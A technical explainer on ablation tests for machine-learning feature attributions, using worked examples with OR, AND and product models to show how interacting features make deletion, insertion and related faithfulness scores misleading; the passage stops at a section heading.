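# Ablation tests of AI explanations: ignored feature interactions and the dispute over measuring explanation quality

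## What is an ablation test of an explanation?

A machine-learning model turns an input, such as a photograph, a film review or a row of a table, into an output, such as the probability that the photograph shows a goldfish. Large models compute that output using millions or more learned numbers, and a person who reads those numbers learns very little about why one photograph got a high probability and another a low one. Researchers have therefore developed methods that explain individual outputs after the fact. Many of these methods produce a feature attribution, which scores each feature of the input, such as a pixel, word or column, for its part in the output. An ablation test checks the attribution by removing the features with the highest scores, running the model again and measuring how far the output falls, with a large fall counting as evidence for the explanation.

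### A prediction small enough to explain by hand

Take a lender whose model estimates the probability that an applicant will repay a loan. It uses three yes-or-no features, each worth 1 or 0, and adds up their effects:

f = 0.1 + 0.4 · (steady income) + 0.2 · (long credit history) + 0.1 · (savings)

An applicant with all three gets 0.8. The formula gives the attribution directly: income contributed 0.4, history 0.2 and savings 0.1, on top of the 0.1 that every applicant starts with. Lenders in the United States must give a refused applicant the principal reasons for the refusal. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a US bank's proposal to choose those reasons by attribution score.

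Few models in use are plain sums like this one. Attribution methods often proceed as if they were, at least near the input in question. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the name "explanation model" to the simple formula that stands in for the real model, and showed that six existing methods all used the same additive form:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₙzₙ

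Here zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, and φᵢ is the score of feature i. The methods differ in how they find the scores. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), uses regression. It makes many copies of the input with some features switched off, runs the model on each, and fits the additive formula to the results, giving more weight to copies that are more like the original.

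Leave-one-out scoring is simpler. It removes one feature, keeps all the others, and takes the change in output as the score. Removing income from the lender's model takes the output from 0.8 to 0.4, so income scores 0.4. But this tries each feature in only one setting, with everything else present. The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, averages a feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added:

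φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and f(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the share of feature orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, estimates these values. They proved that no other additive scores meet all three of these conditions: the scores add up to the output, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature's effect stays the same or grows in every setting.

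The lender's model is additive, so the order makes no difference, and the leave-one-out scores and Shapley values are both 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The two generally differ for models that aren't additive.

### Why nobody can look up the right answer

Most models have no list of correct scores to compare an explanation with. This is partly because of their size, but also because "the effect of income" has no definite meaning until someone decides how to represent an applicant with no recorded income. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe the usual options, which are to use a fixed reference value, average over incomes drawn from a whole population, or average only over incomes that fit the applicant's other features. The two averages can give different Shapley values unless the features are statistically independent, so even someone who knew the model's exact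 formula would have to choose between them. These choices matter in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Asking people whether an explanation looks right does not fill the gap. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separated two qualities that papers had often run together. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people. Their example of the danger is a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that is persuasive and wrong about the model. They argue that people cannot grade faithfulness at all, since anyone who already understood the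 model would have no need of the explanation. (Researchers can get round this by building models whose workings they know in advance, but a model in ordinary use offers no such help.)

### The test, step by step

An ablation test gets its evidence from the model's own outputs. The procedure has four steps:

1. Rank the features from the highest attribution score to the lowest.
2. Replace the top feature with a baseline, a value that is supposed to carry no information, such as zero, the average in the training data or a grey patch.
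3. Run the model on the altered input and record the output. Then replace the next feature as well, and continue down the ranking.
4. Summarise the curve of outputs in one number, and compare it with the number for a random ranking.

Many attribution methods need a baseline to compute their scores, and an ablation test needs one to remove features. A tester who always uses the same replacement cannot tell whether an explanation scores well because it is good or because its baseline matches the test's. In *BASED-XAI*, Hameed, Sharpe and colleagues (2022) therefore varied the two baselines separately in 1,350 experiments on tabular data. The choice of baseline also matters because a replacement can make the whole input unnatural.

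On the lender's model the calculation takes a few lines. Removing income, then history, then savings takes the output from 0.8 to 0.4, then 0.2, then 0.1. Plot these outputs against the fraction of features removed, join the points with straight lines, and the area underneath is the deletion score:

(1/3) · [ (0.8 + 0.4)/2 + (0.4 + 0.2)/2 + (0.2 + 0.1)/2 ] = 0.35

A lower score is better, because a good ranking lowers the output early. The reverse ranking produces outputs of 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, for a score of 0.55. The average score over all six possible rankings is 0.45.

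The correct ranking gets the lowest deletion score here, as it does in every additive model. Suppose a ranking puts a feature with effect b just ahead of one with a larger effect a. Swapping them lowers the curve by a − b at one point and leaves the rest unchanged, so the deletion score falls by (a − b)/n. Repeating such swaps leads to the correct ranking, which no further swap can improve. This argument assumes that each feature has the same effect regardless of which others have already been removed. When features interact, that assumption is false, and the test can favour the wrong explanation.

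### The scores in use

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced the deletion score for images together with a companion, the insertion score. Insertion starts from an image with everything removed and restores the pixels, highest-ranked first. Write dₖ for the output after k removals and rₖ for the output after k restorations. Then, with k running from 1 to n,

Deletion = (1/n) Σ (dₖ₋₁ + dₖ)/2

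Insertion = (1/n) Σ (rₖ₋₁ + rₖ)/2

An explanation gets a low deletion score when its top features are necessary for the model's output, and a high insertion score when they are enough to restore that output. The two metrics favour different kinds of maps, according to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), which proposes its own attribution method. Deletion starts close to the original image and favours sharp, concentrated maps. Insertion starts from a blank image, far from any real one, and favours maps that spread out, because these add useful secondary detail sooner. The paper's own method did best on deletion, while the method from *RISE* did best on insertion.

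The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, is older. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, defined it as the average fall in output over L steps of removal, with k running from 0 to L:

AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) Σ (d₀ − dₖ)

They then averaged this over all the images in a dataset, and a higher average counts as better. AOPC and the deletion score rank explanations of one input in the same order if both tests use the same replacements and continue until every feature is replaced, because AOPC measures the area above the curve and the deletion score measures the area below it. Samek and colleagues stopped after 100 small squares, which covered 15.7% of the image, so their score depends only on what an explanation ranks near the top.

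For text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets, defined a pair of scores for a selected set of words R:

Comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

Sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the selected words should lower the model's confidence in its output. Sufficiency should be low, despite its name, because the selected words alone should support the output. Either score can be negative, which means that the model became more confident after part of the text was removed. To apply the scores to an attribution, DeYoung and colleagues select the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words and average the results, a version they also call AOPC.

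All of these scores use only the ranking or the selection. Infidelity also checks the sizes of the attribution scores. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as

Infidelity = E[ ( I · φ − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) )² ]

where I is a random change to the input, I · φ is the change in output that the attribution predicts, and the inner bracket holds the change that occurs. E stands for the average over draws of I, and lower is better. Double every score in the lender's explanation and the deletion score stays at 0.35, but the infidelity rises from 0 to 0.07 when I removes one feature at random.

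Yeh and colleagues also proved that leave-one-out scores are the best possible explanation by infidelity when the perturbation I removes one feature at a time, and that Shapley values are best when it removes sets of features with a particular pattern of frequencies. The choice of removals therefore determines which explanation can get the best infidelity score.

The values below come from the lender's model, once with the correct scores and once with the income and savings scores swapped, which reverses the ranking.

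| Score | Better when | Correct | Reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion | low | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Insertion | high | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| AOPC | high | 0.425 | 0.275 |
| Comprehensiveness of top feature | high | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Sufficiency of top feature | low | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Infidelity, one random removal | low | 0 | 0.06 |

The correct explanation does better on all six. In an additive model with a single baseline, deletion and insertion always add up to the same total (here 0.9), and so do comprehensiveness and sufficiency (here 0.7), so each pair provides only one independent measurement. If deletion and insertion rank two explanations differently, either the model is not additive or the tests used different baselines. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant colour as the baseline for deletion and a blurred image for insertion.

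### Why researchers rely on it

The argument for ablation is mostly that it improves on the alternatives available in 2015, when people judged image explanations largely by eye. Samek and colleagues wanted an automatic measure. They took 5,040 images from each of three collections, replaced small squares with random pixels in the order each explanation gave, and compared three attribution methods with a random order. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network, performed best on all three collections. On one collection, maps based on the model's gradients did worse than a random order. The experiment needed no labels because it tracked the class the model had predicted.

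Petsiuk and colleagues argued for leaving people out of the evaluation. A model may recognise a car partly from the road beneath it. An explanation that highlights the road is then correct, but it scores worse on a test that compares it with a box drawn around the car. Deletion and insertion avoid this penalty, and nobody has to draw boxes. They also take little computation, since a full deletion curve for n features needs n + 1 runs of an existing model and no new training. Some versions do need labels, however. Hameed and colleagues measure the model's performance against known outcomes, while the image tests measure its confidence in its own prediction.

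*ERASER* shows how much the words people consider important can differ from the words that affect a model's output. On film reviews, attention weights (numbers inside the network that set how much each word contributes to the next stage) matched the words human annotators had marked better than LIME did, scoring 0.417 against 0.280 on a measure of agreement. But LIME's top words mattered more to the output, with a comprehensiveness of 0.187, against 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random words. On a fact-checking dataset, LIME's comprehensiveness was 0.212, while attention's was 0.037, barely above the 0.034 for random words. Attention looks more plausible here and LIME more faithful, although LIME has an advantage in this test because it also finds its scores by deleting words.

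These scores are still the usual measures. Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey calls infidelity standard, and Shanklin and colleagues give infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness as their first examples of how researchers now measure faithfulness. *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports insertion and deletion scores for image classification, object detection, matching phrases to image regions, and captioning. Its method searches directly for an order of image regions that restores the output quickly when they are added and destroys it when they are removed. A good insertion score is therefore weaker evidence than it was in 2018. It shows that the search succeeded at something very close to what the score measures, but does not establish whether the explanation is faithful in any wider sense.

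### Interaction and correlation

Jacovi and Goldberg identified the assumption behind tests that erase parts of an input: each part contributes independently of the others. Features that break this assumption interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another. For two features, write f(1,1) for the output with both present, f(1,0) and f(0,1) for the output with one of them, and f(0,0) for the output with neither. The interaction is the second difference:

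f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

The second difference is the effect of one feature when the other is present, minus its effect when the other is absent. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, use it to detect interactions, because it is zero whenever the output is a sum of separate effects. In the lender's model, with savings present throughout, the second difference for income and history is 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0. If a model gives the phrase "not bad" a 0.7 probability of being positive, "bad" alone 0.1, "not" alone 0.45 and a blank 0.5, the second difference is 0.7 − 0.45 − 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.65. The word "not" adds 0.6 next to "bad" and subtracts 0.05 without it, so no single number describes its effect.

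When a model has more than two features, the tester has to choose values for the others while varying the pair. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) keeps the others at their actual values, and notes that Shapley interaction indices average the same kind of difference over many sets of other features.

Whether two features interact also depends on the units of the output. Many classifiers add up evidence as a logit and then convert the total to a probability. Suppose two features each add 2 to a logit that starts at −4. They do not interact on the logit scale, but the probabilities are 0.02 with neither feature, 0.12 with either one and 0.50 with both, a second difference of 0.28. Tsang and colleagues work with logits, whereas Petsiuk and colleagues and DeYoung and colleagues record probabilities, so an interaction that exists only on the probability scale can affect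 a deletion or comprehensiveness score.

Features can be correlated in the data without interacting in the model. Applicants with steady incomes tend to have savings, but the lender's model still adds the two effects, so their second difference is zero. A model can also multiply two features that are unrelated in the data. Correlation causes its own trouble for ablation, because removing one of two correlated features can produce a combination that did not appear in the training data.

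Papers often confuse interaction with dependence, partly because both change how important a feature seems. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) gives an example of each from house prices. Longitude and latitude interact, since they predict little separately but a great deal in combination with the other features, because together they fix the location. Nearness to the ocean predicts well by itself, but longitude and latitude can replace it. This is an example of dependence, the general term for features that carry overlapping information. The paper's scores measure how well features predict prices across a whole dataset, while an ablation test usually concerns one output, but the same confusion can arise in both.

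They also show that the effects of correlation and interaction can cancel exactly. Suppose the target is X₁ + X₂ + √6 · X₁X₂, where the features are normally distributed with variance 1 and correlation 0.5. Each feature alone explains half of the variance, and together they explain all of it. Two uncorrelated features that add up without interacting give the same three figures.

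## How do interacting features mislead an ablation test?

A lender's model might approve anyone who has a steady income or a guarantor. An applicant with both would still get the loan after losing one, so an ablation test that removes income first shows no change, and income looks irrelevant. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) raised this objection in general form in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* When a model computes the OR of two active inputs, whichever input the tester removes first appears to have no effect. The test then attributes the whole effect to the other input, although both play the same role.

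Such redundancy is common in language. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) gives the example of a review that calls a film "great, superb and beautiful". Deleting any one of the adjectives leaves the review plainly positive.

### When either feature is enough

Take a model with three features, each 1 when present and 0 when removed:

f = 6 · (a OR b) + 2c

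With all the features present, the output is 8. The Shapley value of a is the average amount it adds across all the orders in which the features could be added. In half of them, a comes before b and adds 6. In the other half, b has already added the 6 and a adds nothing, so the average is 3. The same is true of b, and c always adds 2, so the Shapley values for a, b and c are 3, 3 and 2. The leave-one-out scores are 0, 0 and 2 because c is the only feature whose removal alone changes the output.

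The Shapley ranking is a, b, c (or b, a, c, which makes no difference). The leave-one-out ranking starts with c. An ablation test could be expected to settle which is better, but the result depends on how many features the tester removes:

| Features removed | Drop with Shapley ranking (a, b, c) | Drop with leave-one-out ranking (c, a, b) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top one | 0 | 2 |
| Top two | 6 | 2 |
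| All three | 8 | 8 |

The leave-one-out ranking looks more faithful after one removal, and the Shapley ranking looks more faithful after two. Both measurements are accurate, but they capture different aspects of the model. A paper that reports a single cut-off chooses one of these aspects, perhaps unintentionally.

In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) state a condition that rules out such reversals. One ranking is best at every cut-off if the best sets are nested, meaning that the best pair contains the best single feature, the best three contain the best pair, and so on. They state the condition for features kept, but it applies equally to features removed. The OR example fails it because the most damaging single removal is c, but the most damaging pair is a and b. Additive models always meet the condition.

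A similar reversal occurs in practice. Zhou and Shah tested explanations of a RoBERTa language model that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. When they removed only the top word, leave-one-out scoring did best, changing the model's decision on 26.4% of sentences, against 25.5% for LIME and 23.0% for SHAP. Zhou and Shah prove that no explanation can beat leave-one-out scores on single removals, so this result was guaranteed. Over the whole sequence of removals, its comprehensiveness was much lower, at 0.509 against 0.682 for LIME and 0.612 for SHAP. Redundant words would produce this drop, although the experiment doesn't isolate them as the cause.

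Some testers put most weight on the early part of the deletion curve. *MCIR* (2026) interprets the later part separately because interactions, leftover redundancy and increasingly unnatural inputs may affect it. That is sensible for unnatural inputs, but in the OR example the first deletion is the misleading one. The five cut-offs in *ERASER* have a similar weakness, because four of them remove no more than 20% of the words. Suppose 30 words of a 100-word review support the same verdict and any one of them is enough to produce it. A ranking that correctly puts all 30 on top would show no drop at those four cut-offs.

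A zero drop is therefore weak evidence that a feature doesn't matter. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) gives the same warning about features extracted from a network's internal activity, where deleting one feature may shift many others by amounts too small to detect.

### When features work only together

Now replace the OR with an AND, and add a separate feature d:

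f = 6abc + 3d

The output is 9 with all features present and 6 lower if any of a, b and c is missing. When features are added one at a time, the last of these three to be added raises the output by 6. Each is last in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 2, and d has 3. The Shapley ranking is d, a, b, c.

Removing features in that order gives outputs of 9, 6, 0, 0 and 0. Restoring them in that order gives 0, 3, 3, 3 and 9. The trapezoid rule then gives

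Deletion = (1/4) · (7.5 + 3 + 0 + 0) = 2.625

Insertion = (1/4) · (1.5 + 3 + 3 + 6) = 3.375

Moving a to the front changes the removal outputs to 9, 3, 0, 0 and 0, and the restoration outputs to 0, 0, 3, 3 and 9. Since a, b and c are interchangeable, the 24 possible orders come down to four cases, which differ only in the position of d:

| Order | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
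| --- | --- | --- |
| d, a, b, c | 2.625 | 3.375 |
| a, d, b, c | 1.875 | 2.625 |
| a, b, d, c | 2.625 | 1.875 |
| a, b, c, d | 3.375 | 2.625 |

The ranking a, d, b, c scores best on the deletion test, while d, a, b, c scores best on the insertion test. Removing any one of a, b and c destroys their joint effect, so the output falls fastest when a is removed first and d second. Restoring the joint effect takes all three features, so the output rises fastest when d is inserted first. This disagreement cannot occur in a linear model, for which *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that the methods that are optimal for deletion are also optimal for insertion.

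The order with the best deletion score, 1.875, puts a first and b and c last, although all three do exactly the same thing in the model. Shapley values and leave-one-out scores both treat interchangeable features equally, so they rank a, b and c together, either ahead of d or behind it. The best deletion score such a method can get is 2.625. To reach 1.875, a method has to score a above b, which nothing in the model justifies. Leave-one-out scoring does worst here, with a deletion score of 3.375. It gives a, b and c scores of 6 each and d a score of 3, so it ranks d last, and removing b and c after a doesn't change the output any further.

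*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) contains an example with the same property, though the paper uses it to make another point. The model is 0.7(x₁ AND x₂) + 0.3(x₃ AND x₄), with all four features present. The highest possible comprehensiveness, averaged over all removals, is 0.925. Only orders that remove one feature from each pair before removing the second from either can reach it, such as x₁, x₃, x₂, x₄. Removing the stronger pair and then the weaker one gives 0.85.

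When Edin and colleagues replace the ANDs with ORs, the best possible score falls to 0.6, which is below the worst possible score for the AND model, 0.65. They also found large differences between trained networks. On short restaurant and business reviews, the highest attainable score was around 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model, so a score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

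Insertion has its own version of the fault, and the OR example brings it out. For f = 6(a OR b) + 2c, the three distinct cases are:

| Order | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a, b, c | 4.67 | 5.33 |
| a, c, b | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| c, a, b | 5.33 | 4.67 |

The order a, c, b gets the best insertion score, because once a is restored, restoring b adds nothing. The same order gets the worst deletion score of the three. Separating interchangeable features in a ranking can improve its deletion score when they work through an AND, and its insertion score when they work through an OR. A tester who doesn't know which kind of interaction the model contains can't tell which test to trust.

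The test does even worse on exclusive-or, where the output is 1 when exactly one of two features is present and 0 otherwise. With both present the output is 0, removing one raises it to 1, and removing the other returns it to 0. Each leave-one-out score is −1, while each Shapley value is 0, because a feature adds 1 if it comes first and subtracts 1 if it comes second. Both removal orders produce the same curve, so the deletion score cannot distinguish between any two explanations. The rise and fall might alert the tester to an interaction, but *CID* (2025) notes that correlated features and other nonlinear behaviour can also produce such curves.

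### A narrow path through the subsets

These examples all arise because a deletion test checks only some of the possible subsets of features, and the model's output on the rest doesn't affect the score. A model with n features can receive 2ⁿ subsets of them, but the test removes one feature at a time, from the full set to the empty one, so it checks only n + 1. For four features, that is 5 subsets out of 16. For an image cut into 49 patches, it is 50 out of about 563 trillion.

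Very different models can therefore produce the same result. Removing features in the order d, a, b, c gives outputs of 9, 6, 0, 0 and 0 for both 6abc + 3d and 6a + 3d, even though b and c have no effect in the second model. The ranking gets a deletion score of 2.625 for both models.

Insertion distinguishes these two models because it tests a different set of feature subsets. Together, the two tests still cover only 2n subsets, or 8 of the 16 here. Adding the term 5(1 − a)bd to the original model changes neither curve, even though b now adds 5 to the output whenever d is present and a is absent. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) attributes the problem to the assumption that a tester can treat input features as separable, and argues that deletion, insertion and word removal all share this assumption.

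### What happens when someone searches for the best order

Because the score depends only on the order of removal, a computer can search directly for an order that scores well, without using an attribution method. Wang and Wang (2024) did this for image classifiers in *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations*, to find out which orders score best when the search isn't limited to those produced by existing explanation methods.

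They prove that finding the best order is NP-hard, by relating it to the travelling-salesman problem, so for large inputs no known method is both fast and certain to find it. They therefore use two approximations: a greedy search, which at each step removes the patch that lowers the output most, and simulated annealing, which starts from a complete order and repeatedly swaps two patches. Annealing accepts some swaps that worsen the order early on, to avoid getting stuck. The greedy search is enough for an additive model, but annealing did better on real networks.

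Wang and Wang checked how close their annealed orders came to the optimum by cutting images into only 16 patches and finding the most damaging set of each size separately, without requiring each set to contain the smaller ones. No single order can do better than these sets, and the annealed orders almost matched them on ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. This slightly eases the concern about reversals between cut-offs, since one order could be nearly the best at every size. However, the result covers only one network and large patches, and existing attribution methods don't perform the search that produced these orders.

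They then compared the searched orders with eight attribution methods on images divided into 49 patches. Their main score takes the output when the lowest-ranked patches are removed first, subtracts the output when the highest-ranked are removed first, and adds up the differences over all steps. Removing patches from the bottom of a ranking produces the same images as restoring them from the top, so the score is insertion minus deletion, apart from its scale. With black patches as the baseline, the searched orders scored 31.69 on ResNet-18. The best attribution method, Grad-CAM, which builds a heatmap from the network's late layers, scored 16.24. Across six networks, the searched orders scored 1.7 to 2.7 times as high as the best attribution method.

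Part of the gap depends on whether the output is measured in logits or probabilities. When Wang and Wang measured probabilities on ResNet-18, the orders that the search had optimised on logits scored 24.98, far ahead of Grad-CAM but a fifth below the orders optimised for probabilities.

So the top methods in published comparisons got about halfway to the achievable score. In the same ResNet-18 results, Grad-CAM led the next method by 0.32 but trailed the searched order by more than 15. If Grad-CAM is called "the most faithful" because of that lead, readers still learn little about how well it captures the effects of removal.

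Wang and Wang found a problem with some of the searched orders. Orders optimised for deletion alone did very badly on insertion. The patches at the bottom of those rankings were supposed to be unimportant, yet removing them first also made the output fall quickly. Orders optimised for insertion transferred much better to deletion. Wang and Wang blame unnatural inputs, since a search for the fastest fall in output will find patches whose removal disrupts the network. They recommend the combined score first, insertion second, and deletion alone only with great care.

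Interaction can produce the same failure without any unnatural inputs. For 6abc + 3d, the ordering that scores best on deletion is a, d, b, c. It ranks c last, even though removing c first cuts the output from 9 to 3. We therefore can't tell from the failed cross-check whether unnatural inputs or interaction caused the failure. The failure is also not a general reason to prefer insertion, because insertion would separate interchangeable features in a model built on ORs.

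Researchers disagree about whether these searches produce good explanations. Wang and Wang present their orders as a useful explanation of what deletion does, but they also observe that every metric has some explanation that maximises it, and ask, "is that the desired explanation?" Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* that it is not, because the optimised sequences serve to manipulate the input and depart from the aim of reflecting how the model behaves.

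Zhou and Shah took the opposite view two years before Wang and Wang's paper. They argued that researchers who trust comprehensiveness and sufficiency as measures of quality have no reason to use an explanation that scores worse than one a search can find. Their search builds a ranking one word at a time while keeping the 100 best partial rankings. It scored 0.720 on comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, compared with 0.649 for LIME, and took slightly less time than LIME.

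They also checked whether the higher score brought better explanations. They assigned the training labels at random and planted words or sentences that revealed them, so that an accurate model had to rely on the planted text. When they planted a sentence in only one of the two classes, 92% of the top-ranked words from the search belonged to it, compared with 84% for LIME. When they planted sentences in both classes, the figures were 67% for the search and 72% for LIME. When they changed common words such as "a" and "the" in both classes, the figures were 60% for the search and 65% for SHAP. The searched rankings are clearly meaningful, but a sizeable gain in the ablation score brought no consistent gain in finding what the model had used, which is a good reason not to read much into small differences in the score.

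The searches are also taking less computation. Møller and colleagues train a second network to output rankings that do well on the insertion curve, so they don't have to run a new search on each image.

### Do averages and combined scores repair the fault?

Defenders of ablation can reply that nobody should rely on one cut-off, since the full curve averages over all of them. Averaging helps in the OR example. The Shapley ranking, which gives credit to a and b, has a deletion score of 4.67, which is lower and therefore better than the leave-one-out ranking's 5.33.

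Experiments support this up to a point. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) compared many combinations of removal and scoring on images of handwritten digits, and Shapley values gave the best results on both insertion and deletion. The paper attributes this to the tests covering subsets of every size, as the Shapley value does. Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026), in *TempShap*, found a similar advantage in forecasting models, whose inputs are often redundant because, for example, the temperature at noon is a good predictor of the temperature at one o'clock. Scores that changed one input at a time underrated inputs that could substitute for each other. Shapley rankings did better in deletion tests on data not used to compute them.

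An average needs weights, though, and the weights can decide the winner. Zhao and colleagues rescale the output so that the full input counts as 1 and the empty one as 0, and then give each successive drop 0.8 times the weight of the one before. Higher totals are better. Applied to the OR example, this gives

Shapley ranking: 0 + 0.8 · 0.75 + 0.64 · 0.25 = 0.76

Leave-one-out ranking: 0.25 + 0 + 0.64 · 0.75 = 0.73

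If the factor is 0.5 instead of 0.8, the two rankings tie, and below 0.5 the leave-one-out ranking does better. Nothing about the model determines which factor is right.

Checking every subset size tests far fewer than all the subsets, because each ranking is tried on only one subset of each size. The AND example uses the full curve, and the Shapley ranking still loses on deletion by 2.625 to 1.875. Averaging over thousands of inputs won't remove that bias if the model combines features the same way on most of them.

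Edin and colleagues propose a different correction, which rescales each score between the worst and best values that any order could achieve on that model and input. This makes comparisons between models much fairer. On one news dataset, the new ranking of models by comprehensiveness had a correlation of only 0.25 with the original. The ranking of attribution methods hardly changed, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.99 across five datasets. This is as expected, because rescaling cannot change which order is best for a given input. If the order a, d, b, c has the best raw score, it also has the best rescaled score.

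Combining the two tests is a better defence. Write Tₖ for the top k features and Rₖ for the rest. If both tests use the same baseline, the end points cancel and

Insertion − Deletion = (1/n) Σ [ f(Tₖ) − f(Rₖ) ]

with k running from 1 to n − 1. Now suppose the model contains separate effects and interactions between pairs of features, but nothing of higher order. A pair with joint effect w contributes w to the bracket when both of its features are in Tₖ, −w when both are in Rₖ, and nothing when they are on different sides. Giving each feature w/2 of its own would produce exactly the same contributions, and w/2 is the share that each gets in its Shapley value. The bracket is therefore the total Shapley value of the features in Tₖ minus the total for those in Rₖ. Ranking features by Shapley value makes this as large as possible for every k.

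The combined score fixes this fault for models of this kind. The OR example is one of them, since a OR b equals a + b − ab. Its combined score is 0.67 for the order (a, b, c), 0 for (a, c, b), and −0.67 for (c, a, b). Zhao and colleagues rely on a closely related result, which they credit to Mayer and Wüthrich: if a model has only single and pairwise effects, adding the features in any one order and then in reverse is enough to compute the Shapley values exactly.

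The guarantee no longer holds when three features interact. For 6abc + 3d, the orders d, a, b, c and a, d, b, c both have a combined score of 0.75, so the test doesn't distinguish between them. If the effect of d is reduced from 3 to 2.5, the Shapley ranking still puts d first, by 2.5 to 2, but the combined score is 0.375 for d, a, b, c and 0.625 for a, d, b, c. Like deletion, the combined test gives the better score to the order that separates interchangeable features.

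How much this matters depends on how often trained models combine three or more features, and the evidence is indirect. Zhao and colleagues recovered the Shapley values of a linear forecaster almost perfectly from one order and its reverse. For a Transformer network forecasting exchange rates, adding the reverse order helped only a little, which suggests that interactions among three or more inputs affected its errors. Edin and colleagues usually found the limits of their score by keeping five partial orders at a time, but they needed 1,000 for the models trained on news articles. They suspect that several words had to be removed together before the output changed, though they did not test this.

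The argument for the combined score also requires the same baseline in both tests, but researchers usually use two. Møller and colleagues, for example, keep the separate baselines that Petsiuk and colleagues chose. With two baselines, the end points don't cancel and the pairwise guarantee fails. Liu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution for Diverse Modalities and Models*, avoid this problem by removing frequencies from the input instead of pixels, with zero power as the only baseline. They acknowledge that features may interact and treat the combined score as an approximation, yet their claim of greater faithfulness still depends largely on that score.

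Another option is to stop using a single ranking for both tests. In *6abc + 3d*, the fastest way to lower the output differs from the fastest way to raise it, and an explanation that represented the AND could supply both. *Towards Symbolic XAI* (2024) takes a step in this direction by describing a model through logical queries about which features are present and which are absent, then using the queries to choose the order of removal. It reports strong results on two collections of film reviews and credits them to the queries' ability to represent absence as well as presence. The queries can do this because the method gives up the single score per feature that most attribution methods depend on.

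## Can one score per feature describe a model whose features interact?

Take a model that multiplies two features, f = ab, with both present. The output is 1, and it falls to 0 whether a tester removes a, removes b or removes both. An additive explanation predicts each fall by adding up the scores of the removed features. If α is the score of a and β the score of b, getting all three removals right requires

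α = 1, β = 1 and α + β = 1

No two numbers satisfy this, so a bad ablation result doesn't always mean a method computed its scores badly. Sometimes no set of scores could have done well.

### The best scores for a product

The total error over the three removals is

|1 − α| + |1 − β| + |1 − α − β|

This can't be less than 1, because (1 − α) + (1 − β) − (1 − α − β) = 1 whatever the scores are. It equals 1 whenever neither score is above 1 and the two add up to at least 1, so a whole range of explanations tie for first place:

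| Scores (α, β) | Error, a removed | Error, b removed | Error, both removed | Total | Total of squares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.67, 0.67) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |

The Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5) and the leave-one-out scores are (1, 1). The scores (1, 0) wrongly imply that b is irrelevant, yet the test can't distinguish them from the other two pairs.

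Squaring the errors does produce a single best pair of scores, two thirds for each feature. Neither method gives those scores, and they add up to 1.33 for an output of 1. Infidelity squares its errors, so it would favour this pair if the three removals were equally likely. But nothing about the model makes squared errors a better choice than absolute errors.

Insertion doesn't identify a single best pair of scores either. Restoring one feature alone leaves the output at 0, so the scores would have to satisfy α = 0, β = 0 and α + β = 1. The smallest total error is again 1, and even (0, 0) achieves it. Only pairs that add up to 1 can achieve the smallest error on both tests, but (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0) both do.

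### Larger products, and groups of features

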